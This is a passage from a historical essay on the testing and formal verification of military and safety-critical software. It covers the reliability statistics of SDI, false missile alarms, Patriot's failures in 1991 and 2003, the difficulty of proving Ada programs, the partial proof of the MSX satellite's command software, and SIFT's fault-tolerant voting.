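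A government that wants to be 95 per cent confident that its defence would fail in fewer than one attack in 1,000 needs 2,995 realistic, independent trials without a failure. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of n such trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for p = 0.001 first drops below 5 per cent when n is 2,995. If one trial fails, the government needs more than 4,700 in all. Even the weaker claim of fewer than one failure in ten takes 29 trials without a failure. SDI could not have run any realistic trials. During George Bush's presidency, Time magazine reported a General Accounting Office finding that the programme's managers did not plan to test the system as a whole before deploying it.

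In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the same difficulty for systems such as aircraft controls. A common target for these systems is no more than one failure in a billion hours. To reach 95 per cent confidence, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could avoid this by having several teams write the program separately and combining the versions' outputs by vote. The reliability calculation for such a system is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

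Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked what someone may reasonably believe about a program after a period without failures. They considered a person who starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate λ as equally likely. At rate λ, the chance of running for s hours without a failure is e^(−λs). After s failure-free hours, Bayes' rule gives each rate the weight s·e^(−λs), and averaging over all rates gives a chance of s/(s + t) that the program will run for another t hours without failing. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helped but could not support claims of ultra-high reliability.

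For a system that people use on separate occasions, the corresponding chance of success next time, after n successes and no failures, is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With n = 0 it is one half, which reflects only the lack of evidence either way. A target of one failure in 1,000 attacks is much less strict than one in a billion hours, but an aircraft maker can at least gather evidence by accumulating operating hours.

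Engineers can prove without trials that the defence always responds within T seconds, but only if they assume a limit on how many missiles and decoys it has to track, because the computers' workload depends on that number. The theorem might cover up to 2,000 missiles and 20,000 decoys. An enemy who learned those limits could exceed them by building more decoys.

### Staying inactive

The statistics of false activation are almost the reverse, because the defence would have to respond to an attack once, if ever, but would have to decide not to fire repeatedly. At one decision a minute, it would make 525,600 decisions a year. If each has a chance e of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false activation in a year is 1 − (1 − e)^525,600. The table gives the results for this rate and two faster ones. The fastest is the rate at which the Eastport Study Group expected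 a group of satellites to update its picture of a launch area.

| Chance of error per decision | One decision a minute | One a second | One every 10 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 41% | Practically certain | Practically certain |
| One in a billion | 0.05% | 3% | 96% |
| One in a trillion | 0.00005% | 0.003% | 0.3% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, since two decisions ten milliseconds apart use nearly the same data and will usually be right or wrong together. The calculation also covers only random errors. It leaves out systematic ones, such as a program mistaking the moon for an attack, which will happen whenever the moon rises in the same way.

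Testing can at least help estimate the risk of activation by mistake, because every quiet minute is a realistic trial of whether the defence stays inactive. Engineers could connect everything except the weapons and wait. At one decision a minute, they would need 5.7 years without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in a million. For one in a billion, they would need 5,700 years. The results would apply only to peacetime. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) observed that, as far as the public knew, the American and Soviet command systems had never been through a simultaneous high alert. The highest level of conference in the American warning procedure, which brings in the president, had never met.

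The risk of false activation also grows with the number of platforms. If 100 satellites can each open fire on their own, and each has one chance in 1,000 of doing so falsely in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 9.5 per cent. Failures with a common cause would reduce that chance, to as little as 0.1 per cent if the satellites always failed together, but then all 100 would fire at once. Martin Moore discussed such a system in Shore, McCarthy and Moore (1985), *RISKS-1.10*, an issue of an electronic digest on computer risks. He wrote, mistakenly, that common causes would not change the chance of at least one false activation, but he also noted that a country could explain away one false activation more easily than many.

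Common causes do more damage when an attack is real. Moore supposed that a new Soviet method of avoiding detection had worked against one platform and had a 70 per cent chance of working against each of the others. The chance that 40 or more of the 100 platforms would respond would then be less than 2 per cent. Requiring two platforms to agree before either fires would reduce false activations but make failures to respond to a real attack more likely.

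Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that in any given minute an attack has one chance in 100 million of beginning, or about one in 190 years, and a false alarm has one chance in a million. False alarms will then outnumber true ones by 100 to 1. An officer who sees a sudden warning in quiet times therefore has good reason to suspect the equipment.

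### What caused the false alarms

On 5 October 1960 the Thule radar detected the rising moon and reported an attack to the North American air defence command, NORAD, with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. According to Smith, the officers doubted the report because the station was new, international tension was not particularly high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. An attempt to override the false signal then failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

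A radar echo takes about two and a half seconds to return from the moon, but only about two hundredths of a second from a missile 3,000 kilometres away. A proof of the warning program would presumably have assumed that all echoes come from objects near the Earth. An astronomer might have objected to that assumption if it had been written down.

On 9 November 1979 someone at NORAD loaded a tape of simulated attack data into a computer that, through human error, was connected to the live warning system. The alert lasted six minutes, and ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada. According to Smith, the computer had gone into service automatically because the primary machine had a problem.

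Proof could have helped more here. Borning reported that the main practical use of design proofs in the mid-1980s was in computer security, where they could show that information never flows in a forbidden direction. A requirement that test data never reach an operational display has the same form. An attempt to prove that requirement could have failed at the point where the second computer took over, if the model had included that computer and the connections its operators could make.

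SDI would have badly needed such a proof. The Eastport Study Group wanted engineers to keep testing the system after deployment by passing simulated data to and from the satellites in orbit. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, defended the project in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) and recommended testing with simulated attacks because a computer cannot distinguish them from real ones, but the 1979 tape caused an alert for the same reason.

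In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The screens cleared, then indicated an attack by land-based missiles, while a display at the Pentagon showed missiles launched from submarines. About 100 bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. But NORAD, which supplied the displays' data, had no sign of an attack, and the numbers followed no logical pattern. The duty officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the error would recur, and it did three days later.

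The false warning was caused by a faulty chip in a computer that passed NORAD's data to the other command posts. To test the lines, this computer constantly sent filler messages in the same format as an attack warning, but with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zeros. The messages contained none of the standard codes for detecting errors.

A proof that assumed the hardware worked would have missed this fault. If the specification had also required that no single failed chip could cause a warning, the proof would have failed immediately, because every random digit was a valid number of missiles. If the sender had added a 16-bit code computed from the rest of the message, only about one randomly altered message in 65,000 would have passed the check, and engineers could have proved that the receiver rejected the rest.

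Borning could not establish whether the Soviet warning system had produced similar alarms. It had, on 26 September 1983, but the incident became public only in the 1990s. Satellite data indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar detected no missiles. The satellite sensors had apparently picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, which resembled missile exhaust. As at Thule, a proof about the software would not have exposed the mistake.

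### Time for a human decision

People stopped all these alarms from leading to anything worse, and Borning thought that the United States had not been close to launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. Those officers had several minutes and a second source of information. NORAD's procedures required an independent system, such as radar, to confirm satellite warnings. The radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect a Soviet land-based missile within 15 minutes of launch, about halfway through its flight.

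By then the boost phase would have been over for about ten minutes. Borning estimated that a boost-phase defence would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, less than half the time the officers needed to cancel the alert of 3 June. The Heritage Foundation wrote that the phase lasted four or five minutes, but an interceptor travelling at 8 kilometres a second takes just over four minutes to reach a missile 2,000 kilometres away. In a five-minute boost phase, that leaves 50 seconds to detect the launch, decide and fire. For a missile 1,000 kilometres away, it leaves almost three minutes.

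Senators discussed this question on 25 April 1984, at the hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Strategic defense and anti-satellite weapons* (1984). According to newspaper reports, administration witnesses conceded that the response might have to be so fast that a computer would make the decision. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the President that he was out of the decision-making process.

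The Heritage Foundation answered five years later that the Pentagon did not intend to leave the decision to computers. A human commander would have to authorise the system to open fire and could also shut it down. The software could use an interlock like the one in the first section, and engineers could prove that no weapon fires without the commander's order. But giving the order would use up some of the time the response property allows, and a proof that the commander gave it would not show that there was an attack.

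How well a commander prevents false activations depends on what the commander knows besides the alarm. The chance of a false activation is the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that the commander accepts it. If there is one false alarm a year and commanders accept one in 100, a false activation will happen about once a century. In June 1980 the officers could call NORAD and compare several displays. A commander with less than a minute to decide and no information except the alarm might accept nearly all false alarms.

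The Heritage Foundation also argued that an accidental activation would do little harm. The design it favoured, Brilliant Pebbles, consisted of thousands of small satellites that would destroy missiles by colliding with them. The satellites carried no explosives and would burn up if they fell into the atmosphere. Borning agreed that a false activation would in itself be less serious than firing a nuclear missile. But some of the weapons then under study used nuclear explosions to power lasers, and others would have been launched from submarines on rockets that the Soviet Union might not have been able to tell quickly from an attack. He was most worried that an activation could trigger responses by other American forces, or a series of alerts on both sides. The Heritage Foundation's argument is convincing about debris from Brilliant Pebbles, but it does not address how Soviet commanders would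 have reacted.

General James Abrahamson, who directed SDI, suggested to Congress that important parts of the system should be under automatic control only during a crisis. If crises took up ten days a year, this would remove 97 per cent of the time in which an automatic false activation could occur. Borning objected that a crisis was the worst possible time for a false activation. Abrahamson's suggestion has some merit, since an alarm during a crisis is more likely to be genuine. But the other side's forces would also be on alert, and their officers would be less willing to assume that an activation was a mistake. The Eastport Study Group left the matter open. It thought that people had to control strategic forces while the system evolved, but that a purely defensive force might not need the same degree of control as an offensive one.

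### Patriot at Dhahran

SDI never faced either test, but Patriot, a much smaller American air and missile defence system, has failed both. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have defended the area did not fire.

The General Accounting Office explained the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). After Patriot's radar first detected an object, the program predicted where it should appear next and looked for it only in a small region, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by 1/10 to get seconds. In binary, 1/10 repeats forever, like 1/3 in decimal. Patriot's 24-bit registers cut it off, so the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095.

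After 100 hours, the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, and the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. The range gate was off by 55 metres after eight hours, 137 metres after 20 hours and 687 metres after 100. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so the radar searched for the Scud in the wrong place.

A slightly slow clock is usually harmless when a program only subtracts one reading from another, because the errors nearly cancel. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel wrote in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into some parts of Patriot's software but not others. The program was therefore comparing times with different errors.

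An attempted proof could have exposed this fault. If the invariant is that the computed time is never wrong by more than a hundredth of a second, the induction fails, because each tick of the clock adds a little more error. The invariant can be proved only for runs of less than three hours, so the proof would need the environment assumption that crews restart the system at least that often. Patriot's designers had expected it to move frequently and run for only a few hours at a time. Writing the assumption down would have given the crews in Saudi Arabia a definite limit on running time. The proof would not have shown that an interceptor would have hit the Scud, and experts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped in that war.

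On 11 February, the Army learned from Israeli data that Patriot lost accuracy after eight hours of running. On 21 February it warned users about "very long" running times without specifying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. This was the kind of field repair Parnas had described, and other batteries could still benefit from it. SDI's computers would have had to run for years before their first battle. At Patriot's rate of drift, their clocks would have been wrong by 30 seconds after one year.

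### Patriot and allied aircraft in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both airmen. A Ministry of Defence inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot's program had classified the aircraft from its flight path as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad because they had to cover the many such missiles in use around the world. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery was also working without its full communications equipment, so its crew had little information from elsewhere.

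A person did authorise the shot. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed the missile was coming at them, and had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the program would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed if the crew had waited. The commander's approval, on which the Heritage Foundation relied, gave little protection here because the crew's main evidence was the program's mistaken classification.

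On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that the operators saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile and received an order to ready their launchers, but no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

Both cases would count as unintended engagements under current American rules on autonomous weapons, but they offer different opportunities for proof. Nothing in the findings on the Tornado suggests that the program broke its classification rules, so a proof that it followed them would have succeeded. A stricter rule against firing at anything that fails to answer an identification signal would also stop Patriot from firing at enemy missiles, which don't answer either. Any rule that lets Patriot fire at missiles depends on the sensors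 to distinguish a missile from an aircraft with a broken transponder.

The F/A-18 case is closer to the altered interlock in the first section, where arming a weapon no longer required authority. An attempt to prove that readying a launcher can never cause a shot without a separate order would have failed in automatic mode. The designers could have removed the mode, but then operators might not have time to approve each shot when several ballistic missiles arrive close together, and the battery would violate the response property. The balance of risks was very different in 2003. According to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles.

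## Proof languages for military Ada software, 1985 to 1994

A proof about a weapon's software depends on the programming language the software is written in. Hoare's rule for x := x + 1 works only if the language gives that instruction exactly the meaning the rule assumes, and a proof cannot be completed if the program contains an instruction for which nobody has a rule.

According to the General Accounting Office (GAO), the Pentagon's systems used more than 300 programming languages in 1974, which made programs expensive to maintain and difficult to move between computers. The Pentagon began work on a common language in 1976 and made the result, Ada, a military standard in 1980. The SDI Organization later required Ada for all its software.

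The early requirements for Ada mentioned proof as a desirable goal, but the finished language was large and had many features that made proof difficult. *Ada Verification System (AVS) Studies* (IIT Research Institute, 1987) gives the most systematic account of these features, going through the Ada manual construct by construct. The institute did this work for the Defense Communications Engineering Center, not for SDI. The Pentagon's computer security centre wanted to extend proofs from the designs of its most secure systems to their code, and the code would have to be in Ada.

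### What Ada made hard to prove

Some obstacles to proof were easy to remove, such as calls that pass the same variable for two output parameters. If a routine sets output parameter A to 0 and output parameter B to 1, the obvious proof rule implies that one of the caller's variables is then 0 and the other is 1. But if the caller passes X for both, X ends up as 1 and the result is false. IIT Research Institute recommended forbidding such calls, which programmers never need to make.

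Fractions were a worse problem, because a computer that adds 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 may not get exactly 1, and the Ada standard did not specify how far off the answer could be. The institute concluded that verifiable software could not use real numbers, although a reviewer of its draft pointed out that numerical analysts had methods for bounding such errors. Software that tracks missiles can hardly avoid real numbers, and the error in Patriot's clock showed that a small rounding error can do serious damage.

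The institute also found no way to verify that a section of Ada code would finish within a specified time. So in 1987 engineers might have proved the safety property of a firing interlock written in Ada, but not the timed response property that a missile defence also needs.

The two greatest difficulties were exceptions and tasks. When a fault occurs, such as a number too large for its variable, Ada raises an exception, and the program abandons what it was doing and jumps to a piece of code called a handler. If the current routine has no handler, the exception passes to its caller, then to that routine's caller, and so on. It may reach a routine several levels away whose author did not know it could occur. The state of the data is also uncertain. If a routine for adding a missile to a list fails halfway, its caller cannot determine whether the count of missiles already includes the new one.

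The usual solution was to prove that exceptions never happen. John McHugh, at the University of Texas, had worked out how to do this for Gypsy, a language with similar exceptions. For each exception, he derived a condition that rules it out, so anyone who proved the condition could ignore the exception. He set aside exceptions with causes outside the program, such as the loss of a satellite, which SDI's software would have had to survive.

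IIT Research Institute considered tasks, the parts of an Ada program that run in parallel, by far the harder problem. A proof must first treat each task as an isolated program, then show that the tasks affect one another only where they are meant to communicate and that they never all end up waiting for each other. Every researcher the institute cited agreed that tasks must not share variables, and several also wanted to stop programs from creating new tasks while running. The institute doubted that what remained would still be much like Ada, or useful for what tasks were meant to do. In 1994, the team that verified part of a missile defence satellite's software still knew of no proof system that could handle Ada tasks.

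### Annotating a program

The main specification language for Ada was Anna, short for "annotated Ada", which David Luckham's group at Stanford developed. Its statements are comments with a special mark at the start of the line. An ordinary Ada compiler ignores them, while Anna's own tools read them. A small routine that adds one to the number of missiles being tracked might look like this:

```
procedure Add_Track (Count : in out Integer);
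--| where in  (Count < 2000),
--|       out (Count = in Count + 1);

procedure Add_Track (Count : in out Integer) is
begin
   Count := Count + 1;
end Add_Track;
```

The first annotation is the precondition that the list has fewer than 2,000 missiles. The second is the postcondition, in which *in Count* means the value Count had at the start. To prove the postcondition, one replaces Count with Count + 1, as Hoare's rule requires, and gets Count + 1 = *in Count* + 1. This is true when the routine begins, because Count still has its original value. The precondition also rules out an exception, since any computer likely to run the program can represent 2,000 as an integer. Wherever the program calls Add_Track, one must also prove that Count is below 2,000, which may require an environment assumption about the size of the attack.

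Luckham's group had designed Anna mainly for checking programs as they run. Its tools turned the annotations into extra instructions that test them during execution. If a 2,001st missile appears, the check detects the violation only after it has happened. Such checks help during testing but are much less useful in battle, and they slow the program down. Anna also had no annotations for tasks.

Odyssey Research Associates, a company in Ithaca, New York, set out to make annotations of this kind usable for proof. Its system, Penelope, used a specification language called Larch/Ada, which divided a specification into two layers. One defined mathematical ideas, such as what it means for a list to be in order, without mentioning any program. The other used those ideas to annotate Ada routines. Penelope worked out the verification conditions as the programmer wrote, so the program and its proof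 could be developed together. By 1993 its developers had used it on about 300 lines of a package of calendar routines in a demonstration for NASA.

Gypsy, a separate language that Don Good's group in Texas designed for proof from the start, avoided Ada's problems. Its specifications and programs use the same notation. Functions cannot change anything outside themselves, and parallel processes communicate only through message buffers. These features made proof much easier, but a proof of a Gypsy program does not carry over to a program in Ada.

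### The largest verified program

According to IIT Research Institute, the largest system with verified code in operation in 1987 had 4,211 lines. It was probably the network interface that Good's group had written in Gypsy and that Boyer and Moore put at just over 4,200 lines. If so, no larger verified system had gone into operation since Parnas resigned, and the largest was written in a language that SDI's contractors were not allowed to use.

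The Office of Technology Assessment's range for the SDI software corresponds to 6 million to 90 million lines, or about 1,400 to 21,000 times the size of the largest verified system. IIT Research Institute expected a formal specification to be at least as long as the code, and conservatively estimated that the proofs would be ten times as long as the two combined. A program of 10 million lines would then need at least 10 million lines of specification and 200 million lines of proof.

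No tool could yet verify Ada programs. The Stanford team had spent about 20 person-years on a verifier for Pascal, a much smaller language. The institute used this figure to estimate, very roughly, that a verifier for Ada without tasks would take 30 person-years, and that adding tasks would take much more. The Pentagon could afford this, but the shortage of people was a more serious problem. Few understood formal methods well enough to apply them, and even fewer also knew Ada.

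The institute nevertheless thought that only proof could greatly increase confidence in critical software. The main alternative was IBM's "cleanroom" method, in which programmers verify their code by human reasoning. The institute rejected it as inadequate for the most secure systems. One reviewer disagreed with the comparison, noting that cleanroom, unlike code proof, had succeeded on large systems. This was a strong objection for SDI, since a better method was of little use if it could not be applied to most of the program.

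### What the SDI Organization commissioned

The SDI Organization asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that works for the Pentagon, to review the available methods for testing and verifying SDI software. In the resulting report, *SDS Software Testing and Evaluation*, Youngblut, Brykczynski and colleagues (1989) accepted much of the critics' description of the problem. They wrote that no one had ever developed a system of comparable size, and that the failure Parnas predicted might well happen if the developers left testing until late, as was customary.

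Youngblut and colleagues considered it feasible to prove properties of high-level designs, but thought that proofs of code would remain limited to small, critical components. They wanted developers to choose those components early, because ordinary design decisions can make a later proof impossible. They regarded proof and testing as complementary, and remarked that even supporters of proof would be unlikely to fly in an untested aircraft. Testing runs the software on the actual machine, so it can reveal that the model behind a proof is wrong.

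They identified three fundamental problems that researchers were studying but had not reported results on. The first was deadlines. Whether a program meets a deadline depends on the algorithm, the compiler, scheduling and hardware speed, so a proof would have to cover all of them. Engineers usually allowed for the worst case, which was safe but led them to build more computing power than they normally needed. The second was distribution. Messages between satellites take time, so no satellite can know the current state of the whole system, and a proof cannot assume that it does. The third was damage, since existing methods assumed that the sensors and computers worked. Parnas had raised two of these difficulties, parallel activity and damage, in 1985, and both were still unsolved in 1989.

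Youngblut and colleagues recommended research on all three. They also proposed demonstrations on real problems, including verified runtime software for Ada programs and verified secure communication over noisy channels. Testing needed almost as much attention. They cited a 1981 survey of twelve organisations that developed or checked military software, in which only one developer systematically compared programs with their specifications during unit testing. They thought the survey still described normal practice. More money alone would not solve the problem, because there were not enough researchers to carry out the contracts.

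The Pentagon's National Computer Security Center had announced that all verification of the missile defence software would use Gypsy, but the SDI Organization insisted on Ada. Developers could satisfy both by proving a design in Gypsy and then arguing informally that the Ada code matched it. Honeywell had done something similar for SCOMP, at the time the only system with the centre's highest security rating, by proving properties of a formal design and writing the program in C. But a proof of the design would not reveal ordinary programming errors, which occur in the step from design to code. Proving the Ada code itself required systems still in development, such as Penelope and AVA, a verifiable form of Ada from the Texas firm Computational Logic.

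*Innovative Science and Technology (IST) in Support of SDI BM/C3* (Balko, Albini and colleagues, 1988), another study for the SDI Organization, set out priorities for basic research on battle management. Its main recommendations concerned command structures, aids for human decisions and the mathematics of very large systems, and did not include program proof.

Agencies other than the SDI Organization paid for much of the work on proving Ada programs. The Institute for Defense Analyses held workshops on the subject in 1985, but its *Proceedings of the Second IDA Workshop on Formal Specification and Verification* lists the Ada Joint Program Office, which managed the language, as the sponsor. In the clearest example of a proof in missile defence research, the satellite belonged to the SDI Organization, but the National Security Agency sponsored the proof because it was interested in secure computers.

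### The tracking software of a missile defence satellite

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Midcourse Space Experiment, an unarmed satellite for observing missiles and other objects in the middle of their flight. According to Huebschman, in *The MSX Spacecraft System Design*, it carried 11 optical instruments and was the largest and most complex of the 55 spacecraft the laboratory had made.

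In 1993 a team at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that advises the Air Force on space systems, tried to verify part of the software that kept the MSX satellite pointed at its target. *Using SDVS to Assess the Correctness of Ada Software* (Menas, Bouler and colleagues, 1994) gives an overview of the project, and *Specification and Correctness Proofs of the MSX Ada Software* (Menas, Bouler and Doner, 1993) gives the details.

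The team could not verify the tracking calculations because its proof system did not handle real numbers, so the team chose the code that received new settings from the ground. Before each observation, controllers sent up four-byte commands containing the parameters for tracking the next target. The software had to assemble these commands into messages and store them. There were 61 types of message, each for a different parameter.

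One message carries a table of nine numbers and takes 14 commands to send. The first command contains a code for "new message", a code for where to store it, the number of the message type and the first byte of data. Each later command contains a code for "continuation" and up to three more bytes. The 36 bytes of data are followed by a two-byte checksum, which is computed from the rest of the message to reveal transmission errors. The program removes the codes and repacks the data into 16-bit words. A programming error in this step could have put a wrong value into the tracking software and spoiled an observation.

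In the original program, a short routine ran whenever a command arrived and put the command in a buffer. One task built messages from the buffer and placed them in a queue, another took them out and stored them, and a third coordinated the two. These steps could happen in many orders. The queue held 30 messages, and if it was full, the next one might be lost.

### State deltas and symbolic execution

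The team used the State Delta Verification System, or SDVS, which the Aerospace Corporation had developed. A state delta is a formula which says that if something is true now, something else will become true later. For the instruction x := x + 1, a simplified version is:

```
pre:   .pc = at(increment)
mod:   x, pc
post:  #x = .x + 1  and  #pc = at(next)
```

Here *pc* is the program's current position. A dot marks a value now and # marks a value later. The *mod* line lists everything that may change in between, so only x and the position can change. SDVS translated an entire Ada program into formulas of this kind. The specification was another state delta, and the user had to prove that it followed from the program.

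The proof uses symbolic execution, which runs the program with letters in place of numbers. If x starts as *a*, it is *a* + 1 after the instruction above, whatever number *a* stands for. When the program reaches a choice that depends on *a*, the proof splits into cases. When the program reaches a loop that may repeat any number of times, the proof requires induction.

SDVS accepted roughly the equivalent of Pascal without real numbers, together with Ada's packages for grouping routines, so the team had to change the program before it could prove anything. After examining 18 units of the software, it kept about 900 lines and turned the tasks into ordinary procedures. It also wrote a main program, called a scheduler, to run them in a fixed order:

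```
loop
   read the first command of the next message
   read the remaining commands of that message
   build the message
   store the message
end loop
```

The team did not have time to verify the routines written in assembly language, so it wrote Ada substitutes. The original parity check tested whether commands had been damaged in transmission, but its substitute always returned true. The team also followed each message only until the program handed it over for storage, since assembly code did the rest.

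### Fifty-seven types out of sixty-one

The first proof covered a single message of three commands, and the full record of SDVS's steps was over 350 pages long. The next proof covered an endless stream of messages of two types. The aim was then to prove that the program correctly processes an endless stream in which each message can be any of the 61 types.

The proof was by induction on the number of passes through the loop. The invariant was, in essence, that after n passes the program has correctly output the first n messages and is ready for the next. The base case took only two commands, because before the first pass there are no messages to check and most of the variables have known values. For the inductive step, the team assumed the invariant after n passes and executed the loop symbolically once more. The path through the loop depends on the length of the message, which depends on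 its type, so the team split this step into 61 cases, each with only one path to follow.

The cases were so similar that the team added new commands to SDVS and wrote one general proof for all of them. The team estimated that the whole proof would take at least seven days to run, and the computer never stayed up that long, so they ran the cases a few at a time and completed 57. The other four cases, which covered the longest messages, each needed more memory than SDVS could provide, even after the team had raised the limit from about 70 megabytes to 300. Whether the program was correct for those four message types therefore remained unproven either way.

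Menas and colleagues estimated that they spent more than half of their time dealing with faults in SDVS and with limits on time and memory. They had previously tried the system only on short textbook programs. Their proof was about 80 pages long, and SDVS's record of it was several thousand pages long.

The team found two errors in the satellite's software while reading the code and writing to its developers at Johns Hopkins, not through the proof. The developers had not yet tested the software extensively. The errors support Smith's view that preparing a proof exposes ordinary mistakes. They are weaker evidence for the value of the proof itself, since a careful reader with no prover might also have found them.

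### What the proof covered

For the 57 types, the theorem establishes that the rewritten program turns each group of commands into the right message and produces the messages in the right order, however long the stream. It holds only if every message arrives complete and undamaged, with a correct checksum, and only for the order of events in the team's scheduler.

The formal description of the input was narrower still. It required the first byte of a message to be exactly 1 and the first byte of each later command to be exactly 8, so the first bit of each command, the parity bit, was always 0. In real commands this bit would vary with the data, because the sender sets it to make the total number of ones even or odd, depending on the convention. Taken literally, the theorem therefore does not apply to most real streams of commands. The program probably treated those streams in the same way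 as the ones the theorem covers, since its parity check always returned true, but the theorem does not prove this.

Menas and colleagues stated that they had not verified the original code. They had chosen their changes so that if the rewritten program failed to process a message, the original would also fail when its tasks ran in the same order. This made the rewritten program good for finding faults in the original. But the correctness of the rewritten program did not establish that the original was correct, because the original's tasks could also run in other orders.

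The scheduler excluded the most dangerous situations. It waited for a complete message and processed it before accepting more commands, so the queue never held more than one message and could not overflow. The team suspected that any remaining errors were in the excluded situations. Its source documents did not specify exactly what the program should do in unusual cases such as a lost command, so even a proof system that could handle Ada tasks would have had nothing to check the program against in those cases.

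The satellite went into orbit in 1996, but it could not have been running the program in the proof, which ignored parity errors and could not receive commands while it was busy. The original programmers had used assembly routines to convert one type of number to another because their compiler did not handle Ada's own conversions properly. The team replaced those routines with Ada conversions, which suited SDVS. The proof of the rewritten program therefore assumed that the compiler handled these conversions correctly, although the laboratory knew that it did not.

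Late in the project, the team began proving once what a routine does and using the result as a lemma, instead of executing the routine symbolically every time the program called it. They finished this for two of the main routines and successfully reran the proof for one type of message. Menas and colleagues expected the lemmas to save enough time and memory to allow more realistic schedulers, and probably to complete the four missing message types, but the project's year was over.

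Other engineers avoided the rewriting by restricting the language before they wrote the program. On a later British defence project, King, Hammond and colleagues used SPARK, a subset of Ada that at first left out tasks and exceptions. They proved about 9,000 verification conditions for the code.

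## Proofs for trains, aircraft and spacecraft, 1983 to 2011

The team that formally verified part of the MSX satellite's software began with a finished program and had to rewrite it to suit the prover. Other engineers, working on aircraft computers and railway signals, designed their systems for proof from the beginning. These systems are much easier to specify than a missile defence because their requirements change little over decades, engineers understand the physics, and no enemy is trying to violate the assumptions about the environment.

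### Why three computers cannot outvote one

In the 1970s NASA's Langley Research Center was preparing for airliners that would save fuel by being aerodynamically unstable. A pilot could not fly one by hand if its computers failed, so NASA wanted less than one chance in a billion of a computer failure during a ten-hour flight. *Development and Analysis of the Software Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer* (Goldberg, Green and colleagues, 1984) explained why no single computer could meet this target. Such a computer would contain several hundred chips, each with about one chance in ten million of failing in any hour. With 300 chips, about one ten-hour flight in 3,300 would have a failure.

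Goldberg and his colleagues worked at SRI International, a California research institute that designed SIFT for NASA. SIFT had five to eight identical computers. It ran each critical task on at least three of them and used the majority result. The executive, the program that organised this, was only about 800 lines long.

A majority vote is useful only if the working computers start from the same data. Designers had generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one faulty one. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, showed in 1980 that they cannot, because a faulty computer may send different values to different neighbours. Suppose computer A reads a sensor and sends the reading to B and C, which then compare what they received. Here are two cases:

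| Faulty computer | A sends to B | A sends to C | C reports to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| A | 100 | 200 | 200 |

B receives 100 from A and 200 from C in both cases, so it cannot tell which computer is faulty. When C is faulty, B must use 100, the true reading, so it must also use 100 when A is faulty. By the same argument, C must use the 200 it received from A. The two working computers then calculate with different readings and may send different commands to the aircraft's controls.

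A fourth computer solves the problem. A sends the reading to B, C and D. Each of them passes on the value it received to the other two, then takes the majority of its three values. If D is faulty, B and C still hold at least two copies of the true reading. If A is faulty and sends 100, 200 and 300, the other three are all working and end up with the same three values. There is no majority, so they all use the same default value. The reading is lost, but the three computers agree without identifying the faulty one.

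In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some are traitors. Engineers have since called such faults Byzantine. Tolerating m of them takes 3m + 1 computers, so two faults require seven. With unforgeable signatures on messages, three computers can tolerate one fault. The Army's Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command paid for part of this work, but the solution suits aircraft better than missile defence. It assumes that every message sent arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a failure to send one can be detected. Wires inside an aircraft can come close to meeting these assumptions, but links between satellites under attack probably could not.

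### SIFT and its reviewers

SRI described SIFT in four models, each more detailed than the one above it. In the top model, roughly, every task produces the right result as long as enough of the computers running it are working. The models below it added voting, timetables and messages, and the lowest consisted of preconditions and postconditions for the executive's routines. SRI then set out to prove that each model implied the one above it and that the Pascal code satisfied the lowest. A 1982 paper announced that the proof for a system in a safe state was complete, from the top model down to the Pascal code.

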